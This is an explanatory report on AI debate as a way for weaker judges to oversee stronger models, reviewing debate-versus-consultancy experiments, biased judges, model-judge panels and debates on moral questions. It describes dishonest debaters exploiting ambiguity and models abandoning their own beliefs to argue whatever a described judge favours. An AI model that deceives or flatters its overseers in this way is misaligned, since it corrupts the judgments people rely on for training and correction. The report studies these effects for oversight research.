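If debate helps only by bringing out hidden evidence, it should help less when the judge can already see everything. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using AI models as judges. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. The team used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, only the debaters could see a text, as in the story experiments. In five others, on mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, nothing was hidden from the judge, so the debaters' only advantage was greater ability. The ninth used images that everyone could see.

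On the tasks with a hidden text, debate beat both consultancy and answering without the text for every judge except the weakest. Giving the judge the text worked better still. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, debate again beat consultancy, but its advantage over simply letting the judge answer mostly disappeared:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate than alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better with debate ($p = 0.037$).
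- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference ($p = 0.1$).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, did worse with debate.

Overall, more persuasive debaters still made verdicts more accurate, but the effect was weaker than in Khan's experiment and hard to see on tasks where no information was hidden from the judges. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training had prepared the judges to answer questions but not to judge debates, so better-trained judges might benefit more.

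They also read 24 debates in which their best judge had picked the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 were about questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the interpretation that suited its answer. Both problems seem likely to arise in ethics, where a judge may fail to recognize a good objection and where words such as "harm" have several meanings.

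Later work has partly revised these conclusions. When Carro and colleagues ran debates in which no text was hidden from the judges, people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it ($p = 0.028$), while most weaker model judges did not improve as much. Model judges may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond when nothing is hidden. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that the main benefit of debate appeared during training, which the 2024 experiments did not include.

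### What beating consultancy proves

Most of the positive results compare debate with consultancy, and the rules of consultancy make it easy to beat. The researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a judge accepts a right answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. The judge's accuracy is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b).$$

The consultant is randomly assigned the right or wrong answer to defend, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right exactly 50% of the time, however much the consultant knows. The designers chose this rule to imitate the worst case of approval-based training, in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones, and to give both answers the same starting odds as in debate. But an ordinary chatbot doesn't choose its answer at random.

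In a 2024 post, Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If it chooses correctly with probability $c$, the judge's accuracy becomes

$$c\,a + (1-c)(1-b).$$

On the hidden-text tasks that Kenton and colleagues used, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be right just as often without checking anything. Khan's human judges reached the same accuracy after debate, though on a different mix of questions. An earlier experiment showed that a single adviser can be useful. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or people working alone.

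Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and the other opposes it. On the hidden-text tasks, judges reached more accurate verdicts with open consultancy. They mostly accepted what the consultant told them, and the consultant was usually right. But when the model had chosen a wrong answer, judges noticed far more often in debate than in consultancy.

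These invented figures show how both can be true. A model answers 100 questions and gets 88 right. After consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. After debate, the judge accepts 85% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. The judge is correct on about 85 questions with consultancy and 81 with debate, but accepts about 11 wrong answers with consultancy and 5 with debate. Someone who just wants answers might prefer consultancy, while a developer who will reward the model for whatever the judge accepts has more reason to choose debate, although the judge then rejects about 13 right answers instead of 4.

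The comparison with open debate also has a weakness. The researchers reused sessions in which the assigned side matched the model's own answer, instead of running new ones in which models chose their sides. The opponent had to attack that answer even if it was right. OpenAI's original rules allowed both debaters to give the same answer, which Kenton and colleagues suggest trying.

Consultancy also differs from debate in two ways, because the judge hears only one side and nobody responds to it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the two with "double consultancy", in which a judge hears a consultant for each answer but the consultants don't respond to each other. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with debate. On harder ones, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and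 65.7%. Much of debate's apparent advantage over consultancy therefore came from the judge hearing both sides, and the debaters' responses to each other helped mainly on the harder questions.

### From stories to moral questions

Debate would probably help with the facts in the dispute over draining the aquifer, for the same reason it helped with stories. If Alice leaves out a groundwater report or a contract promising water to a neighbouring town, Bob can quote it and the judge can check the quotation.

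No passage hidden from the judge could settle whether that promise matters more than cheap water for poor households. The closest comparison is with the tasks in which judges saw the same information as the debaters, where debate gave model judges little or no advantage over answering alone. But even those tasks had clear answers, because Kenton and colleagues, like Khan's team before them, dropped the business ethics questions from one of their collections for lacking clearly right and wrong answers.

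Verified quotations also prove less in ethics. Bob can quote the contract to show that the city made a promise, but not how much the promise should count. If Alice quotes a philosopher accurately, she proves only that the philosopher wrote those words. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which debaters can give the judge verified evidence. They point out that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. In ethics, the debater could similarly invent a consistent moral outlook under which draining the aquifer is acceptable, and the judge would have no original text to compare it with.

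Even for stories, the marked answers were not perfect. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, debaters rated about 10% of them as completely arguable and another 3% as wrong. The researchers handled this by telling everyone that the judge's task was to pick the answer the question's writer had marked, which settles any ambiguity. But nobody has marked an answer to whether a city should drain its aquifer, and what that question means may depend on the city's own goals and values. The researchers warn that debaters could exploit this ambiguity by persuading a judge to accept a framing of the question that goes against the judge's interests.

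The marked answers also let judges find out after each debate whether they had been right, and they learned to vote strongly against debaters caught in an obvious lie. Judges of moral debates would get such feedback only on factual claims, such as those about the groundwater report.

Finally, the judges had no personal stake in questions such as whether a fictional ship was delivering its passengers to bounty hunters. Even so, a false intuition contributed to 29% of their wrong verdicts in debates. Someone judging the aquifer debate, by contrast, might live in the city, pay its water bills or already have strong opinions about duties to future people. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested debate with judges who held strong existing views, or on ethical and political questions. Later studies, such as *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), have recruited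 judges with existing beliefs, but those beliefs concerned factual claims with a designated correct answer.

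## Experiments with human judges who already hold a view

Two groups of researchers have tested debate with judges who already held views on the subject. Their experiments come closer to value questions than the reading tasks do, because the debaters have to change some judges' minds as well as inform them. But both studies asked only factual questions, so the researchers knew which judges were wrong.

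Carro and colleagues say they kept to factual questions because the subjects on which people hold the strongest beliefs, such as politically polarised ones, often lack an answer that anyone can verify. An experiment on those subjects could show that a debate had changed the judges' views, but not that they judged better afterwards. The one earlier debate experiment they cite on subjective questions, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), measured how persuasive the debaters were.

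### Judges with opposing views on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States about the pandemic and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views. The other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. A judge marked a claim true or false, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time. The judge could ask questions throughout and answered again at the end. The AI systems could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges couldn't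 look up either.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The ten-point gap between the final figures is statistically significant ($p < 0.01$). The gap was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the gap among sceptics could be due to chance ($p = 0.2$).

Debate made both mainstream judges and sceptics about seven points more accurate, so these results don't show that it works better on people with mainstream views. The groups differed in how they responded to a lone consultant, who made mainstream judges 7.5 points less accurate and sceptics 5 points more accurate. That difference is uncertain, since a test of whether prior belief changed the effect of debate relative to consultancy gave $p = 0.13$.

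Debate helped mostly by protecting right answers, which one of the debaters defended. Mainstream judges gave up a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. The judges weren't especially stubborn, since across both groups they kept a right answer only 49% of the time when a consultant argued against it.

Debate was worse at correcting judges who were confident in a wrong answer. Judges who started with a wrong answer corrected it in 61.5% of debates when their initial confidence was below 40, and in 33.3% when it was above 70. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of these confident errors, which is not significantly different from the rate for debate. So there is no sign that adding an opponent helped correct the errors that most resemble convictions.

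Debate did make judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Judges would have scored 0.25 by always saying they were 50% confident, so their confidence after consultancy was less accurate than that.

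The comparison is flawed because the judges in the debates were more practised, and probably more careful, than those in the consultancies. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Initial accuracy was about the same in the debates as in the consultancies, which is somewhat reassuring, but judges who know equally much about COVID-19 can still differ in how well they weigh arguments.

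The judges' convictions also had little effect on their first answers. Mainstream judges were right 64.2% of the time before the debates and sceptics 62.0%. The study recruited people with strong views, but those views didn't settle many of the claims they judged, such as whether men often have more antibodies than women after exposure.

The first version of the study tested climate claims only with model judges. The published version also tests them with human judges, and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4–10% across the two subjects.

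### When the starting belief is wrong

Carro and colleagues built their questions so that a judge's general belief would affect the answer. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. On supersonic aircraft, participants first said whether anyone has built aircraft that fly reliably faster than sound, then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. According to one, the government banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. According to the other, it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. People who think supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to choose the second statement, which is false.

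Each participant then read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. Of the full study's 507 participants, 92 judged a debate on their own and 80 questioned a consultant. The table shows their results beside those on COVID-19.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
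| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, right general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, wrong general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| Carro and colleagues, all | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.25% → 48.75% |

The overall rise with debate is statistically significant ($p = 0.028$), but the fall with consultancy is not. Even so, consultancy raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did.

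The debate judges started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so they could have improved without learning anything. Someone who drops a wrong view and guesses will be right half the time. This alone could account for nearly 9 of the 16 points. But the changes in the judges' answers suggest that they did learn something. Of the 92 judges, 23 changed their answer, 19 from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. If 23 judges picked at random had changed their answer, only 13 or 14 would have moved to the right one.

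The final accuracy of 57.6%, or 53 right answers out of 92, is far too low to use. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 68%, so the judges may have done no better than chance even after the debate. The OpenAI team that ran the physics debates wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. A developer who trained a model on these verdicts would reward the false answer in about 42% of debates, and in more than half of those where the judge held the wrong general belief.

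The overall figure also depends on the mix of judges, because the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of the two kinds. If four fifths of the judges had started with the right general belief, the same results for each kind would give a final accuracy of about 65%. A developer could also keep only the confident verdicts. When Carro and colleagues did this with judges from two of their experiments, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but only slightly more than a quarter of the judges were that confident.

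The paper tests the changes under debate and consultancy separately, and it publishes no direct comparison of the two for human judges. One significant change and one insignificant change don't establish that the two differ. A rough calculation from the published counts gives $p \approx 0.3$ for the difference in final accuracy and, before any correction for the number of tests in the study, $p \approx 0.03$ for the difference in how much judges improved. The second result slightly overstates the evidence for debate, because the debate group happened to start with more errors to correct. Before reading anything, judges with the wrong general belief were right 20% of the time in the debate group and 37.5% in the consultancy group. The COVID-19 study, despite its own flaw, is better evidence that debate beats consultancy.

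Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes the general belief or just the answer to one question. Another 89 people, who were right 50.6% of the time beforehand, scored 58.4% on a related claim after the debate, which was not significantly above chance. The researchers note that this is almost the same final accuracy as when the question matched the debate, and take it as a sign that the effect carries over. But the uncertainty around that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so it doesn't settle whether someone who learned from a debate that the United States banned supersonic flights also concluded that the aircraft existed.

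### Votes and discussions

One way to get better judgments from weak judges is to combine their answers. After the debates, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. They compared each group's majority answer before and after the debate, first with equal votes and then with votes weighted by confidence.

| Decision rule | All groups | Most members had the right general belief | Most members had the wrong general belief |
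|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% → 62.5% | 66.7% → 83.3% | 19.4% → 41.7% |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% → 65.3% | 72.2% → 86.1% | 19.4% → 44.4% |

Both overall gains are significant ($p = 0.028$), and 65.3% is the highest accuracy human judges reached in the study. Most of the gain came from the debate rather than the voting. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, individual judges were right about 59% of the time after a debate. By Condorcet's theorem, three independent judges who are each right that often should reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, and the groups did. Weighting votes by confidence added about three more points.

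If judges' errors are independent, a larger jury makes the majority more reliable only when each judge is right more than half the time. About 70 judges who are each right 57.6% of the time would give a correct majority in 90% of debates. A jury of the same size drawn from people with the wrong general belief, who are each right 44.4% of the time, would do so in only about 17%. A developer can't tell which kind of jury they have without knowing the answers.

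Discussion improved accuracy less than voting did. In one experiment, groups of two to four people talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that took opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

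### Model judges with an assigned belief

Developers would like to replace human judges with models in most debates because models are cheaper and faster. Both studies therefore also assigned beliefs to models and tested them as judges.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of each human participant and asked it to judge as that person. These persona judges were right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Humans were right in 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona in 69.8%. The researchers take this as a sign that persona judges could help supervise advanced systems.

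However, the persona judges imitated the people poorly. After a debate, they gave the same verdict as the person they imitated 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for GPT-4o without a persona. Two judges with unrelated errors, one right 78.5% of the time and the other 70.1%, would agree about 61% of the time. The mismatch may not matter for questions about COVID-19, where the aim is to be right, but on a value question, the reason to give a judge someone's outlook would be to find out what that person would decide.

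Carro and colleagues found less encouraging results. With no assigned belief, the models answered most questions correctly before debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers then told the larger models to hold either the right or the wrong general belief.

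| Judge | Told the right belief | Told the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, debate pushed the judge further towards whatever it had been told to believe. The shifts for Claude are too small to be significant here, but the same pattern appeared in all seven of the study's experiments with panels of models. The other three models corrected some of their errors, but the best of them, GPT-4o, was still wrong 73% of the time when it had been assigned a wrong belief. The instructions may partly explain this, because the models were told both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they met strong reasons. A model that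 kept its belief may have given more weight to the first instruction.

Another weakness of panels of models was that judges tended to give in to the majority. Carro and colleagues had three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate after giving some of them the right belief and the others the wrong one. Judges in a correct minority gave in more often than those in an incorrect minority, even though the correct judges had reported more confidence. In panels of three, 25.8% of judges in a correct minority abandoned the right answer, while 17.7% of those in an incorrect minority adopted it. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

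The researchers suggest that this could challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is weak, since the difference was not significant after correction and no one had trained these judges to argue. The difference also reversed in panels that mixed models and personas. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1% of correct minority judges gave in, compared with 27.8% of incorrect ones. The study can't show whether the mix of models or the mix of personas caused the reversal.

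Uniform panels do badly partly because their members make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models at judging whether answers are correct, gives a formula for this. If each of $K$ judges errs with probability $\epsilon$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\bar{\rho}$, the variance of the panel's error is

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\left[1+(K-1)\bar{\rho}\right].$$

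Averaging the verdicts of three judges cuts the variance by two thirds if their errors are unrelated, but by only 13% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best jury of three in *SLMJury* was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. People who grew up with the same moral assumptions may also make correlated errors, and there is no answer key for estimating the correlation.

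### Factual and moral convictions

Convictions about masks and about future people probably affect how someone reads a debate in much the same way. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022) reports that, in an experiment on energy policy, people found arguments more persuasive the better the arguments fitted their existing attitude. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017), crowdworkers read arguments on issues such as the death penalty, and those who began neutral changed their beliefs more than those with entrenched views. All the kinds of argument tested had some effect, so people with entrenched views could still be moved.

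People may also want a belief to be true. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) models such motivated reasoning as if the person received an extra signal in favour of the preferred belief each time they met new information. In terms of odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{strength of evidence} \times \text{pull of the motive}.$$

Suppose a judge gives odds of 4 to 1 that masks don't work, then reads evidence that is eight times as likely if they do work as if they don't. The odds should fall to 1 to 2, a 33% chance that masks don't work. If the judge's motive counts as an extra 3 to 1 in favour of the old belief, the odds fall only to 3 to 2, or 60%. Another equally strong piece of evidence would still change the judge's mind. But if the motive outweighs each new piece of evidence, no amount of evidence will. The same could happen to a judge who doesn't want to pay for a sea barrier.

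A debater has to respond differently to the two kinds of conviction. The COVID-19 debaters relied mainly on evidence. Two AI models classified the debaters' tactics and agreed that the debaters had cited conflicting evidence in 67% of cases. The models found few appeals to empathy or personal stories. In the debate about the barrier, evidence could likewise correct a judge who rejects the barrier because they think the sea won't rise. If the judge rejects it because they think the deaths of people not yet born matter less, the debater has no study to cite. The debater can point out that this view conflicts with something else the judge believes, but the judge may then give up the other belief instead.

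Refusing to change one's mind is also harder to assess on moral questions than on factual ones. A judge who has seen good evidence that cloth masks are less effective and still denies it has made a mistake. But a judge who can't find the flaw in a long argument that enough headaches are worse than torture may still be reasonable in rejecting the conclusion. Carro and colleagues could sort the 23 changes of mind in their experiment into 19 improvements and 4 errors because they had the answers. Nobody could sort changes of mind about future people this way, because there is no answer key for those questions.

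Weighting votes by confidence would be risky for the same reason. Among human judges in these experiments, confident answers were more often right. But the model judges were more confident in answers that matched the belief they had been given, so those given a wrong belief were less sure of their right answers than of their wrong ones. On moral questions, weighting might simply give more weight to the judges who feel most strongly.

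Testing whether a debate's effect carries over to related questions suits ethics better, because part of the test doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Suppose a judge accepts, after a debate about the sea barrier, that a person's date of birth doesn't affect how much their death matters. Researchers could then ask the judge about burying nuclear waste that might leak in 300 years. The judge should count those future deaths equally, unless they can name a relevant difference between the two cases. If they go back to discounting future deaths without naming one, the debate probably changed their verdict on the barrier but not the belief behind it.

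## Debates held on moral, political and legal questions

Researchers have also held debates on questions with no answer key, where they had to measure something other than accuracy. Some measured how closely verdicts matched what the judge expected beforehand. Others counted changes of mind, or repeated a debate to see whether the verdict stayed the same. The earliest of these experiments was a mock trial that involved no AI.

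### A mock trial with one presenter or two

In English and American courts, opposing lawyers present the evidence, while in much of continental Europe the judge does most of the questioning. In 1972, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested whether hearing from two opposing sides makes people less likely to decide a case the way they expected to before it began. The legal scholar Mirjan Damaska describes and criticises their experiment in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975).

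College students had to decide whether a defendant had acted lawfully when he used force against someone who attacked him in a tavern. One standard allowed as much force as he thought necessary, and the other as much as a reasonable person would have thought necessary. What counts as reasonable force is partly a question of values, and Damaska notes that courts treat such standards as normative.

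The students heard 50 short statements, 25 suggesting that the force was justified and 25 that it wasn't. In some trials, two people read out the statements from tables marked "prosecution" and "defense". In others, one person read all 50. Beforehand, the researchers gave half the students a reason to expect guilt by reading them a series of cases, most of which involved unlawful force.

The number of presenters made no significant difference for students who hadn't heard those cases. Those who had were more likely to convict when there was only one presenter. This gap was widest partway through the trial, when they had heard only the statements against the defendant.

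Like the callback gap in Irving and Askell's proposed résumé experiment, this measure needs no answer key, because other people's cases shouldn't affect this defendant's verdict. But Damaska points out that the students who followed their expectation may have been right. He also distinguishes between reducing wrongful convictions and reducing errors of every kind. These invented figures, for 100 defendants of whom 70 are guilty, show how the two can come apart:

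| Trial | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One presenter | 65 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 17 |
| Two presenters | 52 of 70 | 5 of 30 | 23 |

Having two presenters weakens the expectation of guilt and protects innocent people, but it also produces more wrong verdicts.

Damaska also objected that the students had to accept every statement as true, so the experiment resembled closing arguments more than the presentation of evidence. He added that the case was exactly balanced, so a small push in either direction had an unusually large effect. He thought the difference might disappear if the judges had to find guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

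The first of these objections matters less for debates about values, where both sides often accept the facts and disagree about what follows from them. The 1972 comparison is also fairer in one respect than most of those in AI experiments, which compare debate with a consultant who argues for one answer. The single presenter in the mock trial gave both sides. The closest AI equivalent is a chatbot that lists the arguments for and against a position, which many people would consider a reasonable alternative to debate.

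In a 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's later book, also called *Procedural Justice*, Diamond and Zeisel suggest that two presenters helped because listeners expect advocates to be biased and discount what they say. But listeners may assume a single presenter is balanced and listen less critically. If so, the benefit came from the listeners' suspicion. It can't have come from rebuttals, because the presenters read out statements without answering each other.

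Diamond and Zeisel also doubted that college students could represent adults generally, and thought the experiments exaggerated the difference between the two legal systems. In other experiments in the book, students from the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversary procedure. This is impressive because two of those countries don't use it, but people can prefer a procedure that doesn't give better answers. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that Thibaut and Walker claimed adversary procedure was better at both establishing facts and combating bias. The 1972 experiment supports only the claim about bias.

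### What opposing advocates leave out

A year later, the same researchers studied the advocates in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973). They had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a similar case, in which Adams had stabbed his friend Zemp with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him down and threw something at him. The students spent points to buy facts about the case, then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. The researchers told half of the students that their pay depended partly on winning, and told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.

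Students who were paid to win passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while the others passed on roughly the same mix of facts they had found. This is unsurprising, and debate relies on the opponent to supply whatever an advocate leaves out.

The students also searched harder when their case was weak. When both sides were paid to win, students who found that only 25% of the facts favoured their client bought 27.5 facts on average, while those with 75% in their favour bought 17.0. If each side had passed on only its favourable facts, the judge would have heard about 6.9 facts for the weaker side and 12.8 for the stronger. About 35% of the facts the judge heard would then have favoured the weaker side, compared with 25% of the facts available.

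Opposing advocates can therefore make a one-sided question look more evenly balanced than it is. The evidence is limited, since each of these groups had only eight students. Diamond and Zeisel also doubted that real lawyers would behave this way, because a busy lawyer could give up on a weak case and work on a better one. An AI debater has no other case to turn to, so it would presumably search as hard as it was trained to.

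In a debate about whether a person's date of birth matters morally, a well-trained debater could probably find several respectable arguments for either answer. A judge who hears three good arguments from each side may conclude that the question is close, even if careful reflection would strongly favour one answer. On a factual question, the judge can correct for this impression by asking how strong each piece of evidence is.

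### Why audience votes don't identify the sounder side

Public debates provide many more verdicts than laboratory experiments do. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) describes 78,000 debates from debate.org, a website where two users argued and other users voted on the winner. The topics included politics, religion and philosophy. Voters could also list their political and religious views and their positions on issues such as abortion, so researchers can compare their votes with what they already believed.

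Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie used this collection in 2018 and 2019 to study how voters' prior beliefs and their similarity to the speakers affected the result. According to *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020), their work showed that the audience's beliefs and characteristics matter. *The Moral Debater* (2022) cites a separate 2020 study in which information about users' beliefs and personalities made it easier to predict which arguments would persuade them.

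If a voter's religion helps predict their vote on a debate about abortion, the vote reflects more than the quality of the debate, but the voter may still have judged well. Someone who believes that a fetus has a soul has a reason to accept arguments that an atheist would reject, and both may be reasoning well from their own premises. Researchers can measure how much a prior belief influenced the vote, but they can't measure how much influence was justified.

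One way to reduce this problem is to count changes of mind instead of votes. In many Oxford-style debates, the audience votes on a motion before and after the speeches, and the side that gains more votes wins. This takes account of what people thought at the start, but it gives an advantage to whichever side is less popular. Suppose a share $p$ of the audience supports the motion beforehand, and the debate persuades the same fraction $q$ of each camp to switch. Support then changes by

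$$q(1-p) - qp = q(1-2p).$$

If 30% support the motion and a fifth of each side switches, support rises by 8 percentage points, to 38%. The speakers are equally persuasive, but the side in favour wins because it has more opponents to convert.

A minority position may also gain votes because its arguments are less familiar, since a new argument can persuade an audience more than a better one they already know. Most people have heard that they should help those who are suffering now, but fewer have heard the case for counting deaths in 2150 equally. A speaker can also win votes with an unsound argument if the opponent has no time to answer it. Vote shifts measure persuasion, which is also what approval-based training rewards, so we can't use them to tell whether adding an opponent solved the problem debate is meant to solve.

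### AI debates on 145 moral and other subjective questions

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of AI debate on value questions. The test started with 300 subjective questions. Most were short moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. Another 50 were contested matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

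The debaters were o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. To determine each model's position, the researchers asked it every question five times, recorded its most common answer, and then asked a reworded version. They dropped every question that any of the four models answered inconsistently, which left 145.

This made the models' beliefs easier to identify but probably removed many of the hardest dilemmas. Some of those that remained are barely dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have or whether a judge should accept a bribe.

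Every pair of models debated each question twice, swapping sides in between, with three turns of about 200 words each. In the simultaneous format, each debater could read only the previous rounds before writing. In the sequential format, the second debater could also read what the first had just written. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, judged the debates. The researchers also ran consultancies with the same judge.

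#### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Before each sequential debate and each consultancy, the researchers let a model choose which side to defend. They told it about the judge, whose character they had designed to conflict with the model's own belief. For example, a model that put professional duty ahead of revenge would learn that the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice.

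The models often abandoned their own belief to take the side the judge seemed likely to favour. They rarely did so when given no information about the judge ($p < 0.0001$ for the difference). The two OpenAI models switched more often before debates, while Claude and Gemini switched more often before consultancies, so expecting an opponent didn't reliably keep the models to their beliefs.

The switching is unsurprising, since each model was instructed to win. But it raises a problem for OpenAI's original rules, which let both debaters choose their answers. On a value question, a debater that knows the judge's opinions may find those easiest to defend. If both debaters reason this way, they'll give the same answer and nobody will challenge it. Carro and colleagues avoided this by assigning the second debater the opposite side.

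The experiment doesn't show whether pleasing the judge helps a debater win, because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never played the character described to the debaters and was instructed to be objective.

#### What decided the verdicts

In the sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings, probably because it could answer the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word. The last presenter also had more influence in the mock trials, but people who judged debates about mystery stories favoured the first speaker. Because speaking order can favour either the first or the last speaker, it seems safer to have debaters write simultaneously, or to hold each debate in both orders, than to try to correct for the effect afterwards.

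Some verdicts on moral questions also depended on the skill of the model defending each side. In simultaneous debates, o3 had a win rate of 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4. Each model argued both sides of every question, so a judge who considered only the answers would have given each model a 50% win rate.

However, the judge usually chose the same answer each time it judged a question. The table shows how often its verdict matched its most common verdict on that question. For comparison, the last column shows the figure, calculated for this report, for a judge who tossed a coin each time.

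| Format | Verdicts per question | Matched the most common verdict | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. Another explanation is that one side usually had the better case. For example, a good judge should reject the bribe in all 24 debates, however well the other side argues for taking it. The researchers could have tested this by asking the judge for its opinion before it read any arguments, but they didn't.

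The judge departed from its usual answer less often in debates than in consultancies, where it sometimes heard only the case against that answer. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate also preserved judges' existing answers better than consultancy did, which helped when those answers were right. On a moral question, debate might equally preserve a prejudice, because one of the debaters always defends it.

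### Do these debates show that lying is harder?

*Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024) notes that most research on belief and persuasion examines the audience's beliefs and rarely the speaker's. Carro and colleagues wanted to study the speaker's beliefs because they think lying requires believing that the claim is false. A debater that sincerely defends a wrong answer isn't lying and may argue as well as an honest debater with the right answer.

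In both debates and consultancies, all four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. The researchers conclude that this supports the central premise of debate, that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

There is a simpler explanation for much of this result. The debaters and the judge are all chatbots with broadly similar training, so they may agree about most of these dilemmas. A debater who argues for its own belief is then usually arguing for the judge's belief as well. Suppose the debater and the judge agree on a share $f$ of the questions, and the judge votes for its own view with probability $s$, whoever defends it. The debater's win rate when defending its own belief is

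$$fs + (1-f)(1-s).$$

If the debater and the judge agree on 90% of questions and the judge votes for its own view 84.5% of the time, the debater wins about 78% of debates when it defends its belief and 22% when it argues against it. These results would look like strong evidence that sincerity makes a difference, even though the calculation assumes it makes none.

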